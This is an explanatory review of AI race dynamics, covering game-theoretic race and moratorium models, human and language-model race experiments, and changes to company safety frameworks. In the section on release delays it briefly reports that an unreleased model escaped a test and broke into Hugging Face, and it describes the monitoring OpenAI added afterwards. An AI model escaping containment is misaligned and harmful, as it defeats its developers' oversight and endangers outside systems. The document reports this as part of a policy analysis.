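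Suppose the hazard is a constant 0.9 whenever the leader is beyond the threshold, and the other numbers are the same as in the worked example. The longest detection lag that still allows pacing is then about 0.61 units of time, enough for a cheater to build a lead of 0.30. If the hazard is 0.6, the limit falls to about 0.09 units. A lower hazard does less to discourage cheating, so cheating has to be detected much faster. Once the effective hazard reaches the upper cutoff, pacing is stable however long the lag is.

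This gives companies a selfish reason to reveal their internal progress, for example by letting an outside evaluator work inside the company. The paper mentions METR, an organisation that tests frontier models, as a possible evaluator. Its calculation assumes that a hidden model earns nothing and endangers nobody until the company deploys it. This is questionable because companies already use powerful agents in their own research, and an accident could begin there. That risk might discourage some cheating, since the cheat would face it too, but it would also expose the rival to a danger it could not see.

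### Why information helps in one model and hurts in another

These results seem to contradict Armstrong and colleagues, who found that a race becomes more dangerous when teams know more about each other's capabilities. The findings differ because the teams in each model learn different things and can respond in different ways.

In the 2013 model, teams learn how capable their rivals are but choose their safety level only once, so the information just helps them judge whether a gamble might win the race. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, firms learn what their rivals are doing and can respond. A firm has less to gain from speeding up if it knows its rival will soon notice.

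Even when teams choose only once, learning that a rival is far behind can make a race less intense. Emery-Xu and colleagues quote Albert Einstein, who later said he would have done nothing for the atomic bomb if he had known that Germany would fail to build one.

*Racing to Ruin*, by Fudenberg and Koh, shows that seeing what a rival does can also have mixed effects. In its model, a firm that stops can never restart, and its rival learns about the stop after a random delay. If the delay is long enough, two firms can race until disaster even though each knows the other is rational, because a firm that stopped would fall behind for too long before its rival followed.

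The paper then adds uncertainty about whether the rival is a "crazy type" that never stops. A company that sincerely believed the danger was imaginary would behave the same way. Rational firms can avoid disaster either by stopping together on an agreed date or by having one firm stop first and the other follow. If firms can learn sooner that a rival has stopped, stopping first is safer because a rational rival will follow sooner. But breaking an agreement to stop together also becomes more tempting, since a firm can race a little longer while it waits for proof that the other has stopped.

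In one example, each firm thinks there is only about an 8% chance that its rival is rational. The firms can still stop together if news takes more than about 2.3 units of time to arrive on average. With a shorter delay, each prefers to wait for proof, and the agreement collapses. Stopping first becomes worthwhile only when the delay falls below about 0.56. Between these two values, every equilibrium ends in disaster. A modest improvement in monitoring could therefore do harm even if a large one would help, though this happens only at intermediate levels of trust.

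A rule requiring AI companies to disclose their internal models would be more useful if the companies had already agreed on a pace of development, because the disclosures would then help them catch cheating.

### Two states and a moratorium

The game between governments may have a similar structure. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), a report from the research organisation RAND, models two countries that choose between a normal and an accelerated programme. The countries tend to accelerate when the advantage of being first exceeds the perceived risk of acceleration. When the perceived risk is greater, they may still accelerate, but cooperation becomes more stable. In the basic game, one of the countries is certain to develop AGI, so the game cannot show whether they would agree not to build it.

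Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, ask when a moratorium on superintelligence would serve a state's own interests. They are answering critics who say that each state would keep racing even if both would be better off stopping. Two states choose once between racing and pausing:

- A state that wins safely receives 1.
- A state that loses to a safe rival receives 1 − W. W is the winner's advantage, from 0 (none) to 1 (winner takes all).
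- If the winner loses control of its AI, both states receive −C.
- A racing state that wins has a 15% chance of losing control. A pausing state that wins has none.
- Racing against a state that pauses improves the chance of winning. How much it does so depends on σ, the uncertainty about the technology. A small σ means that a slight advantage in speed or capability usually decides the race.

With two equal states, W = 1 and σ = 0.1, a state that races while the other pauses wins 82% of the time. The payoffs to one state are then:

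| Cost of losing control (C) | Both pause | It races, rival pauses | Both race | It pauses, rival races |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.57 | 0.28 | 0.06 |
| 3 | 0.50 | 0.33 | −0.03 | −0.19 |
| 10 | 0.50 | −0.53 | −1.08 | −1.04 |

When the cost is 1, each state does better by racing whatever the other does, although both would prefer a joint pause, so they face a prisoner's dilemma. When the cost is 3, each does best by copying the other, so each will pause only if it trusts the other to pause too. When the cost is 10, a state does better by pausing even if the other races, because joining the race would add more danger than the chance of winning is worth.

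The general conditions depend on q, the rival's chance of winning if both states make the same choice. Let s be the chance that a racing winner keeps control, here 0.85, and let B = (1 − s)/σ. Pausing is a state's best response to a rival that pauses if

C ≥ Wq(1 − e⁻ᴮ)/(1 − s) − 1,

and its best response to a rival that races if

C ≥ sWq(eᴮ − 1)/(1 − s) − 1.

For the equal states in the table, a joint pause becomes stable at a cost of about 1.6, and racing stops being stable at about 8.9. If σ doubles to 0.2, these thresholds fall to 0.8 and 2.2, because racing is less likely to change who wins. If W falls to 0.7 instead, the thresholds are 0.8 and 5.9.

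An unequal contest can produce a different outcome, which Roussel and colleagues call subversion. Suppose one state would win 88% of the time if both made the same choice. With W = 1 and σ = 0.1, the leader pauses and the weaker state races when the harm from a disaster is between about 1.4 and 3.6. Racing raises the weaker state's chance of winning from 12% to 38%, which it considers worth the danger. Above 3.6, both pause. A clear lead can therefore make a joint pause more secure than equality does, if the weaker state fears disaster enough.

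### How far the moratorium model can be trusted

A state that thought losing control would mean human extinction could easily put the cost above 9, and should then stop even if its rival raced. Neither the United States nor China has stopped, which suggests that their leaders consider the danger smaller or less likely, or do not make decisions in this way. Roussel and colleagues argue that the perceived cost is rising. They point to the 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause, which more than 30,000 people signed, and to the 28 countries that endorsed the Bletchley Declaration on AI risks that year. But most of their evidence of government concern is from 2023 and 2024, before the Trump administration's AI Action Plan made global dominance an explicit aim. The evidence shows growing concern about AI, but not that either government would give up a lead because of it.

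The 15% risk is also uncertain. Roussel and colleagues base it on expert surveys, in which median estimates for human extinction are often around 5%. If racing carried a 5% risk, equal states would need to put the harm from losing control at about 2.9, rather than 1.6, before a joint pause became stable. Two of the paper's seven authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which called in October 2025 for a prohibition on superintelligence until it is safe and has public support. Their affiliation is a reason to look carefully at the choice of inputs, though it does not affect the algebra.

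The payoffs understate the drawbacks of a real moratorium. When both states pause in the model, one of them still wins superintelligence safely, and neither loses anything from the delay. The model therefore compares a fast, dangerous race with a slow, safe one. A moratorium lasting decades would postpone any medical and economic benefits, and some governments might find that delay unacceptable.

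Roussel and colleagues list other simplifications in their model. The two states choose only once, so neither can respond if the other cheats, and they cannot choose to continue development with stricter safety measures. A moratorium would probably be harder to sustain with more states. Leaders who face elections may also care more about the next few years than about their country's long-term interests.

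The model also assumes that both states see the same danger. If one state rated the harm from losing control at 10 and an equally capable rival rated it at 1, the first would pause and the second would race.

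## How people and AI models behave in race experiments

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) paid volunteers to act for two companies racing for "technological supremacy", to see whether people race as the models predict.

### The game

- In each round, both players choose between Safe and Unsafe development without seeing the other's choice. Safe adds 1 to a player's progress and Unsafe adds 1.5.
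- Each round pays a few points. Two Safe players get 1 each and two Unsafe players get 2 each. If they choose differently, the Unsafe player gets 2.4 and the Safe player gets 0.6.
- The race lasts at least five rounds. From then on, it ends after each round with probability 0.2, which makes the average length nine rounds.
- The player with more progress at the end wins 100 points, worth £2. Tied players get 50 points each.
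- Every Unsafe choice adds to a player's risk of a setback that wipes out all their earnings from the race. The risk is the share of rounds in which they chose Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the version of the game. Only a player who wins or ties can suffer a setback.

If both players stick to one choice for the whole race, a player can expect these points:

| Maximum risk | Both Safe | Both Unsafe | Unsafe against a Safe rival | Safe against an Unsafe rival |
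|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 61 | 109 | 5 |
| 60% | 59 | 27 | 49 | 5 |
| 90% | 59 | 7 | 12 | 5 |

At 10%, a player does better by choosing Unsafe, whatever the rival does. At 60% and 90%, each player does best by matching the rival's choice, as in a stag hunt.

Real players can change course, however, and someone who always chooses Safe is easy to beat. In a nine-round race with a maximum risk of 90%, a player who chooses Unsafe once and Safe eight times finishes half a step ahead of such a rival, with only a 10% risk of a setback and an expected payoff of about 99 points.

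### What the players did

Fernández Domingos and Han recruited 471 people online, of whom 340 finished the experiment. The main analysis covers 338 people in 172 pairs and their 2,888 decisions after the first round. Players could see both sides' previous choices, progress and accumulated risk.

Before collecting data, the researchers registered a prediction that people would choose Unsafe less often when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%. They found almost no difference, as people chose Unsafe 56% of the time in both versions. In the 10% version, which the researchers added later, the figure was 64%.

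People therefore responded to the danger much less than game theory would suggest. The paper also compares four simple strategies: always choosing Safe, always choosing Unsafe, starting with Safe and then copying the rival's last move, and starting with Unsafe and then copying. At 90%, the only stable strategy of the four is to start with Safe and then copy, so two players using it would never choose Unsafe.

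Even the difference between the 10% version and the others is uncertain. The researchers ran the versions at different times, and South Africans made up 69% of the players in the 10% version but 23% in the 60% version. The difference is no longer statistically significant after adjusting for nationality, age, sex and attitude to risk.

### Competitive pressure or a taste for risk?

Some people might choose Unsafe because they like taking risks. To test this, the researchers had each player choose one of six gambles before the race. The safest paid 28 points for certain, and the riskiest paid either 2 or 70 points with equal probability. Players who chose riskier gambles were no more likely to choose Unsafe in the race.

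The rival's last move was a much better predictor. In an analysis that also included the player's own last move and position in the race, a player's odds of choosing Unsafe were about 2.4 times as high if the rival had just chosen it. For a player with an otherwise 50% chance of choosing Unsafe, that would mean a 70% chance. The link was weaker in another analysis that allowed for differences between pairs, so some of the apparent copying may come from pairs in which both players happened to favour Unsafe.

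The effect of falling behind is less certain than the paper's title implies. When both players had just chosen Safe, being one step further behind raised the odds of choosing Unsafe by about 34%, enough to turn a 50% chance into 57%. This result is barely statistically significant, and it loses significance if the analysis leaves out the player's first-round choice. When players had just chosen Unsafe themselves, the estimates are reversed, with those further ahead more likely to choose Unsafe again.

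Unsafe choices move a player forward, so people inclined to choose Unsafe are more likely to be in front. This could explain the reversal even if leading does not make people reckless. The experiment cannot fully separate the effect of a player's position from the habits that put them there. Fernández Domingos and Han also looked for these patterns only after their original predictions had failed, which makes a chance finding more likely.

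In the experiment, players' measured taste for risk did not explain why some chose Unsafe more often than others. The experiment does not show how much competition added to unsafe choices, because every player had a rival and the rules of the contest never changed. A useful comparison would have people develop the technology without a rival, at the same speeds and risks. If they still chose Unsafe more than half the time, competition would be a poor explanation for most of those choices.

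### Laggards in other contests

Sport offers better evidence that competitors take more risk when they are behind. In *Interim Rank, Risk Taking, and Performance in Dynamic Tournaments* (2012), Genakos and Pagliero studied 3,763 weightlifters at Olympic Games and at world and European championships between 1990 and 2006. Lifters announce each weight before they attempt it, and a heavier weight brings a better score but a higher chance of failure. Lifters in sixth place announced weights 1.8 kg heavier than they would have in first place, about half the usual increase between attempts.

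Lifters further down took less risk, and below 17th place they were about as cautious as the leader. A lifter far behind has little chance of catching up even with a very heavy lift. The model by Stafford and colleagues predicts the same pattern for states.

Close competition can have a similar effect on everyone. Biathletes ski several laps and stop between them to shoot at targets. Skiing fast just before shooting makes them miss more often. Gürtler, Struth and Thon (2022), in *Competition and Risk-Taking*, found that athletes skied faster before the last shooting round when more rivals were nearby or the nearest ones were closer. Unlike in the AI race game, athletes who said they liked taking risks did take more of them, but differences in how much they liked risk did not explain the effect of competition.

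Being behind can also discourage people. In the laboratory experiment in *Dynamic Patent Races with Absorptive Capacity*, players invested most in research when tied, less when leading and least when behind. Investment costs money whether or not it leads to a win, while an Unsafe move in the AI race game costs nothing unless the player wins or ties. A company that is behind might therefore spend less on research and still cut its safety tests, if cutting them is the cheapest way to catch up.

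### Language models in the same race

Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, put seven language models in the same two-player game, with each model playing against a copy of itself. They compared the models with the people in the original experiment:

| Player | Unsafe choices in the first five rounds |
|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 33% |
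| GPT-5.4-nano | 54% |
| People | 56% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, 3.1 Flash-Lite and 3.5 Flash-Lite | 73% to 83% |

The paper calls these frontier models, but most are small, cheap versions, and the strongest models of late 2026 are not among them.

The paper's subtitle refers to "extreme policies", where a policy is a rule for choosing moves. Most of the models kept to a narrow range of behaviour, often close to always Safe or always Unsafe, while people varied across almost the whole range. Pham and colleagues used an algorithm to group similar races and found eleven common patterns of play. People showed all eleven, but Claude Opus 5 showed only two, and three cautious patterns covered 95% of GPT-5-nano's play. GPT-5.4-nano was an exception, since about half of its play fitted none of the patterns.

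Averages can hide this kind of extreme behaviour. Claude Opus 5 chose Unsafe almost every time when the maximum risk was 10% and almost never when it was 90%, so its average of 33% is a poor guide to what it would do in a particular race. GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe in 12% to 15% of cases at every risk level. GPT-5.4-nano's average was close to the human average, but its choices depended much less than people's did on what its rival had just done.

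Pham and colleagues also ran races with three, four and five companies, using only GPT-5-nano and GPT-5.4-nano:

| Model | Three companies | Four companies | Five companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 16% | 27% | 22% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 84% | 87% | 84% |

Neither model chose Unsafe steadily more often as the number of companies grew. This is only weak evidence against the theory that races with more companies are more dangerous, because adding companies also changed the payoffs in each round and the length of the instructions.

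In these larger races, GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 33% of the time when it was last and 20% when it was leading. But when the prompt gave it a risk-loving personality, it chose Unsafe less often when last (50%) than when leading (63%). Pham and colleagues suspect the same problem that complicates the human results: a player that often chooses Unsafe is more likely to take the lead.

The personality a model was given affected its choices more than its position in the race did. Among the models that Pham and colleagues tested at six levels of risk-taking, switching from the most cautious to the boldest raised the share of Unsafe choices by 51 to 98 percentage points. People's willingness to take risks, measured before the race, made almost no difference. The comparison is not quite fair, because the researchers measured people's attitudes but told the models which attitude to adopt. Still, the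 model results suggest that a company could make its AI agents much more careful or much more reckless by changing a few words in their instructions.

It is also unclear how well the models understood the game. Pham and colleagues tested this in detail only with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a much smaller model from Alibaba that was not among the seven. It answered 97% of questions about the rules correctly, but only 22% of those about how a move would change the state of the race and 17% of those about expected payoffs. Telling it the consequences of each move raised its share of Unsafe choices from 52% to 61%. Larger models probably calculate better, but a model can make a plausible series of moves without keeping track of the race.

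### From games to companies

Games like these can test whether one player's risky move tends to provoke another. They cannot show how often a real AI company would skip a safety test, because its situation differs in several ways:

- **Stakes.** A volunteer could earn a bonus of at most £5. People may gamble more freely with a few pounds than with a company they have spent years building. On the other hand, a prize of hundreds of billions of dollars would create much more pressure than one of £2.
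- **Payoffs.** Players knew exactly what each choice would earn and how much risk it added. A company has to estimate both, and it can also change them, for example by finding a faster way to test its models or by selling to customers who will pay for safety.
- **Outsiders.** A setback hurt only the player who had taken the risk. An AI disaster could also hurt rivals and the public, so a selfish company might be less careful than the volunteers. A company whose leaders care about the public might be more careful.
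- **Organisations.** Each volunteer decided alone and could not talk to the rival. A company has a board, investors and safety staff who may disagree, and it can negotiate with its competitors.

There was also no regulator. *Do LLMs trust AI regulation?* (2025) describes a game with one, in which language models play a regulator, a developer and a user who decides whether to adopt new AI systems. A developer can lose customers or face enforcement for cutting corners, though the players are still models following a prompt.

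Intelligence Rising is a much richer game, in which people play the American and Chinese governments and companies such as Microsoft and Tencent. They can negotiate, spy on each other and use military force. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) describes patterns from 43 games played between 2020 and 2024. Players running companies often told governments that safety was important but neglected it themselves until just before they deployed their most powerful AI. In quite a few games, the side that had fallen behind attacked the leader to stop it from finishing. Players rarely agreed to slow down or develop the technology jointly, and when they did, at least one side usually cheated.

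These patterns fit the theory, but they come from the recollections of three people who helped design the game, ran it and wrote the paper. Only 17 of the 43 games had a written record on the standard form. The players were also unusual: in at least 25 games, more than half worked in AI development or governance or were training to do so. The designers built the game so that companies would pull ahead unless governments acted early, which makes it unsurprising that governments usually reacted too late.

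## What competition has done to safety work in AI companies

In the race models, a team chooses a level of safety, and more safety means slower progress. A real company makes this choice through several decisions: when to release a model, how long to test it first, how to divide staff and compute between safety and other work, and what to publicly commit to doing if a model looks dangerous. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) lists races among the "risk amplifiers" because they put pressure on companies to deploy systems before testing them adequately.

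It is hard to show that competition caused a particular decision. A company may shorten a safety test because of a rival, because of its investors, or because it wrongly believes the test is unnecessary, and it seldom explains which. The evidence is best when the company itself gives competition as the reason.

### Release dates and testing time

OpenAI published an updated safety framework in April 2025. According to The Decoder, this came shortly after reports that the company had significantly shortened its safety reviews since GPT-4. Shorter reviews are consistent with competition lowering standards, but they are weak evidence for it, because the framework combines automated tests with in-depth reviews, and automation could save time without making the tests worse.

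*Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) compares what outside evaluators can do before a release, depending on how much time they have. In three weeks or less, they can find obvious weaknesses through basic prompting and red-teaming (deliberately trying to make a model misbehave), but they usually can't design new tests, adapt old ones, build custom testing software or repeat tests that failed. Longer access takes up more of the company's time and may delay the release, so a company in a hurry will tend to learn about familiar dangers and miss new ones.

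Companies have also delayed releases, though not always by choice. OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 publicly on July 9, 2026, after limiting it to "trusted partners" at the US government's request. *AISN #77* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) notes that the government had earlier asked Anthropic to restrict Fable 5 and Mythos 5 because of concerns about their hacking abilities.

A month later, OpenAI slowed down without a government request. The Straits Times' *OpenAI pauses AI model work amid cyber concerns* (2026) reported on August 8 that the company was pausing some internal work on Astra, an upcoming model, and delaying its wider release. OpenAI wrote in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* that it did this because Astra seemed close to the "Critical" level of hacking ability in the company's framework, and because an unreleased OpenAI model had escaped from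 a test and broken into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models.

Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI paused about two weeks of the training that prepares models for deployment and suspended its largest training run. On September 1, OpenAI confirmed Astra's Critical rating in *Path to Astra*, which meant that, with the right tools and access, the model could find and exploit unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. GPT-6.2 Astra was on the market by mid-November.

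OpenAI's pause is good evidence that a leading company can slow down before its rivals agree to do the same, though it might not have paused without a public security breach. The company later said the pause had hurt its competitive position, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026).

### Staff and compute

The same episode provided a rare figure for how much compute a safety measure requires. OpenAI's new monitoring checks every token, or small piece of text, that a model processes and is meant to raise an alert within 30 minutes of worrying activity. It adds roughly 20% to the compute a model needs. At that rate, a training run that would otherwise take ten weeks would take about twelve on the same chips. OpenAI now requires the monitoring for all reinforcement learning, or training by reward, on its most capable models.

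This is close to the trade-off in the basic race model, but it does not prove that OpenAI skipped monitoring to save time. The company was not monitoring the model that escaped, and its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said this was because it had underestimated what the model could do. A developer without rivals could make the same mistake, although it might be more willing to monitor a model even when it did not expect to need to.

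The evidence about staff is more disputed. In August 2026, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team at the end of July. The team assessed catastrophic risks. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, described the reported change as dividing the work among senior staff in existing teams, apparently without job losses. OpenAI denied disbanding the team and said the research leaders for each risk all reported to its head of safety.

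Both sides agree that senior staff in different teams now lead the work on different risks, but they disagree about whether a Preparedness team still exists. The reported motive was also to streamline before an initial public offering (IPO), the first sale of a company's shares to the public. This motive reflects pressure from investors more than from a rival. Within weeks, *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported that OpenAI was shifting resources towards safety. These reports do not show whether OpenAI's safety work grew or shrank over the year.

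Outsiders would need several years of figures on staff and compute to settle the question, but company leaders tend to give vaguer descriptions. For instance, Dario Amodei of Anthropic wrote in September that his company had always devoted "a substantial fraction" of its efforts to studying, addressing and publicising AI risks.

### Anthropic's pause commitment

The clearest case of competition changing a safety rule is Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks. The company published the first version in September 2023. PC Gamer quotes a passage that would require Anthropic to "temporarily pause training" if its models outgrew its safety procedures. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still described a public commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate safeguards.

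Anthropic (2026) announced version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) on February 24. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, call it the policy's most significant update yet. Anthropic now separates what it will do regardless of its rivals from more ambitious recommendations for the whole industry, and writes that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on July 8 and was still listed by Anthropic as current on December 2, gives a "collective action problem" as the reason for dropping the commitment. Anthropic argues that if one developer paused while others continued without strong protections, the least careful developers would set the pace. The careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research at the frontier, and the world could end up less safe. Anthropic adds that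 this situation "has not yet arisen", so it acted in anticipation of the problem.

Anthropic was equally direct in public. Firstpost quotes a statement to Business Insider in which the company blamed "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation. Semafor quotes an executive who told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". This is strong evidence that competition mattered, because the company had little to gain from admitting it. But competition may not have been the only reason. Blaming rivals is easier than admitting that a promise was too hard to keep, and Anthropic also found that fixed lists of safeguards for future models were too rigid.

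Anthropic replaced its general commitment with three that depend on its competitors. Under these commitments, a model is "highly capable" if it could replace all of Anthropic's researchers and research engineers at a competitive cost, or if it coincides with a dramatic, AI-driven acceleration of progress.

- **Anthropic is ahead.** If it has or will soon have a highly capable model, and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. It will delay development and deployment as needed, "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead".
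- **All competitors are careful.** If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong safety argument, it will match or exceed their overall precautions and delay until it can.
- **A competitor has a better safeguard.** If Anthropic could adopt the safeguard at a similar or lower cost, it will make a significant effort to match it, but will not necessarily delay.

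A conditional promise can be better than an unconditional one, because in a stag hunt, a company that will be careful if its rivals are gives them a reason to be careful too. But neither of Anthropic's commitments applies when a careless competitor is close behind, since the first requires a larger lead and the second requires careful competitors. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, safety is lowest in close races like this.

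The conditions are also hard to verify, and Anthropic expects that it will often lack the information to do so. If two companies each wait for strong evidence that the other is careful, both may keep racing even though both would prefer to slow down.

Some of Anthropic's duties do not depend on what its rivals do. The company has promised to keep its protections against help with chemical and biological weapons at least as strong as they are now, and to publish a report on its models' risks every three to six months. If it justifies going ahead largely by pointing to the risks that other developers already pose, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must both approve the report. It also says it would "strongly consider" pausing in cases that the three commitments do not cover, which is much weaker than promising to pause.

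The new policy still has practical effects. Under it, Anthropic publishes safety goals with target dates. Anthropic reports in *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* that on October 6, almost three months early, it completed an automated system for finding ways around its safeguards against biological weapons. The goal was for the system to do at least as well as the participants in Anthropic's bug bounty, which rewards outsiders for finding such flaws. Anthropic set the goal and judged whether the system met it.

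Many outside observers think Anthropic broke its word. Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that some of them now consider all AI companies' safety commitments worthless. He also asks why Anthropic's rivals should make a commitment that Anthropic cannot.

### OpenAI's clause and its imitators

OpenAI had adopted a clause about rivals ten months before Anthropic's change. Explaining its April 2025 update, OpenAI wrote that if another frontier developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, "we may adjust our requirements". Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause at the time.

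OpenAI attached four conditions to this clause. The company would first confirm that the risks had really changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, check that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its own safeguards "at a level more protective". The duty to acknowledge a change is the most useful to outsiders, because OpenAI could not lower its standards in secret without breaking its own rules. The other three depend on OpenAI's own judgement of how dangerous the world has become. The clause may not last in this form, since OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it was rewriting the framework.

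OpenAI kept its requirements but reserved the right to lower them after a rival had acted, while Anthropic removed its general promise to pause even though no rival had yet forced the decision. Semafor reports that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind has voiced a similar worry that no single company can slow down without regulation.

Comparisons with rivals extend beyond these two clauses. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, examined twelve companies' frameworks and found that several measured risk relative to competitors. They warn that this could weaken standards collectively. If one company drops a safeguard because a rival lacks it, a third can point to two competitors without it, and each decision appears to add only a little to the existing risk.

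The twelve frameworks also leave companies a lot of discretion. Most use phrases like "may consider" or "as appropriate" for major steps such as pausing development, and leave it unclear who can veto a decision. A company under competitive pressure could often continue without breaking a rule.

### How independent reviewers score the companies

Stelling and colleagues at the research organisation SaferAI scored each framework on 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic came first with 34%, Cohere came last with 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that adopted the best practice among the twelve companies on every criterion would have scored 54%.

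| Part of the framework | Best practices combined | Median company |
|---|---|---|
| Risk governance | 75% | 20% |
| Risk treatment | 54% | 21% |
| Risk identification | 47% | 16% |
| Risk analysis and evaluation | 39% | 17% |

The largest gap is in governance measures, such as an internal audit and an executive responsible for risk. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero on internal audit. These measures need no scientific breakthrough, so technical difficulty is a poor excuse for not having them. In other industries, they help stop commercial pressure from overriding safety.

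These scores measure what companies promise in their documents, and a company may do more or less than it promises. Stelling and colleagues also acknowledge that scoring requires subjective judgement and that they assessed whether a commitment was present more than how good it was. They published in December 2025, so Anthropic's 34% does not reflect the policy it adopted in February.

The Future of Life Institute (FLI), a group that campaigns for limits on advanced AI, publishes a broader ranking twice a year. In December, the Summer 2026 edition was still the latest on its website. Seven experts graded nine companies in six areas, and Anthropic led in five, according to Krishan's *The “Safest” AI Company Is Reportedly Linked to a Strike* (2026). Digital Journal's *Global AI industry falls short on safety, think tank warns* (2026) reports that the industry as a whole nevertheless failed on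 existential threats, meaning dangers to humanity's survival or long-term future. Iowa Public Radio's *Left to self-police, AI companies weaken safety commitments, study finds* (2026) adds that leading companies had quietly backed away from some safety protocols.

The existential safety grades were already poor a year earlier. In the Summer 2025 edition, which Grey and Segerie reproduce, Anthropic received a D, Google DeepMind a D- and the other five companies an F. Ranking first is therefore weak evidence that a company is safe enough. Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026) reported in November that FLI ranks Anthropic highest but also criticises it for racing to build AI that can improve itself.

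FLI's experts have to judge plans for systems that do not exist yet, and reasonable reviewers could disagree about the grades. FLI's campaigning is another reason for caution, although SaferAI used a different method and also ranked Anthropic first. Neither ranking can show how much of the industry's poor performance comes from competition, because every frontier company has rivals, which leaves no comparison group.

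### The race to the top

Amodei thinks competition can also raise standards. The aim of what he calls a "race to the top" is to show that responsible practices are possible and then use market pressure to make other companies adopt them. This has been Anthropic's main argument for building frontier models at all. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) distinguishes it from rushing to build safe AI before someone else builds unsafe AI.

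Amodei's main example is hiring. Many people joined Anthropic because it was known for a particular responsible practice. When such candidates accept an offer, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down why they chose Anthropic. After a few candidates do this, he writes, other companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. A rival that wants scarce researchers then has a selfish reason to copy it.

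Customers and the media can have the same effect. A business that prefers a safer model gives other developers a reason to improve theirs, and good press for one company can embarrass the rest. Anthropic also publishes safety techniques that rivals can use, which makes it easier for them to catch up. Publishing detailed risk analyses is meant to help the public judge the whole industry.

Amodei admits a tension in this strategy. A company has more influence over its rivals when it is ahead, although he thinks it has some even when it is not. But a leading company also makes the whole field move faster. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he acknowledges that commercial incentives can also drive a race to the bottom, and it is an open question which effect is stronger.

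The hiring mechanism is plausible. Stelling and colleagues cite research suggesting that companies often respond to public evaluations when their reputation affects recruitment or relations with regulators. But Amodei's account is an anecdote from an interested party, and he refers to the practice only as "X". Rivals may also take an interest in a practice without adopting it. Customers have little reason to pay for protection against a catastrophe that would mostly hurt others.

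Safety frameworks are the best test case for how competition has affected safety work. Anthropic published its first in September 2023, and most of OpenAI's dates from that December. By late 2025, at least twelve companies had published or announced one, more than half of them during 2025, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025). The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that several developers also expanded their frameworks in 2025 to cover dangers such as manipulation and misaligned AI.

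This is what a race to the top would look like. Imitation may have started the practice of publishing frameworks, but government pressure also helped spread it. The twelve frameworks that Stelling and colleagues studied followed the 2024 AI Seoul Summit. California now requires large frontier developers to publish one, and companies can use theirs to show that they comply with the European Union's AI Act.

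The contents of the frameworks are less encouraging. If companies were competing hard on safety, they would copy each other's best measures, and the median would move towards the 54% that those measures add up to, but it was a third of that. Anthropic also now sets a weaker example on the commitment that requires the greatest sacrifice from a company, a promise to stop.

Companies can copy weaker practices too. Nathan Calvin, an AI safety advocate, criticised Anthropic for being the first to write a separate "frontier compliance framework". He considers it weaker than Anthropic's main policy and thinks it lacks binding rules for models used inside the company. OpenAI has also published a separate document on its duties under Californian and European law, though it describes its Preparedness Framework as the foundation of its approach.

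California's law may encourage this separation. It allows fines of up to $1 million for each violation of a developer's own framework, so companies have a reason to keep their most ambitious promises out of the document that regulators enforce. The fine is tiny for the largest developers, though. In late November, Anthropic was bringing in that much revenue in less than seven minutes.

### Restraint that cost something

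A company that only does what is profitable gives little evidence of a race to the top. Amodei therefore points to decisions that cost Anthropic money. One was the limited release of Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, when the company held back its strongest model from general sale. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, reproduces Amodei's defence of the company's record, in which he lists the delay alongside several others:

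- supporting SB 53, the Californian law on frontier AI, when regulation was unpopular;
- filtering requests about biology very aggressively;
- refusing to sell to companies based in China and supporting export controls;
- clashing with the Pentagon;
- contributing 5% of the company's stock to a public benefit fund.

The delay of Mythos is a serious counterexample to the idea that competition always forces an early release. A company that cared only about sales would have had strong reasons to offer the model widely before a rival caught up. But a developer that limits access to a model can still use it to build the next one, losing revenue but little speed. Calvin's criticisms include Anthropic's heavy spending to speed up AI research and the fact that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI development tasks.

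Four months later, OpenAI held back Astra, citing the Hugging Face breach and a threshold in its own framework. During those four months, the US government had also asked for limits on the release of GPT-5.6. OpenAI may have been following Anthropic's example, which would fit the order of events, but the breach, the threshold or the government's request could each have led to the same decision without Mythos.

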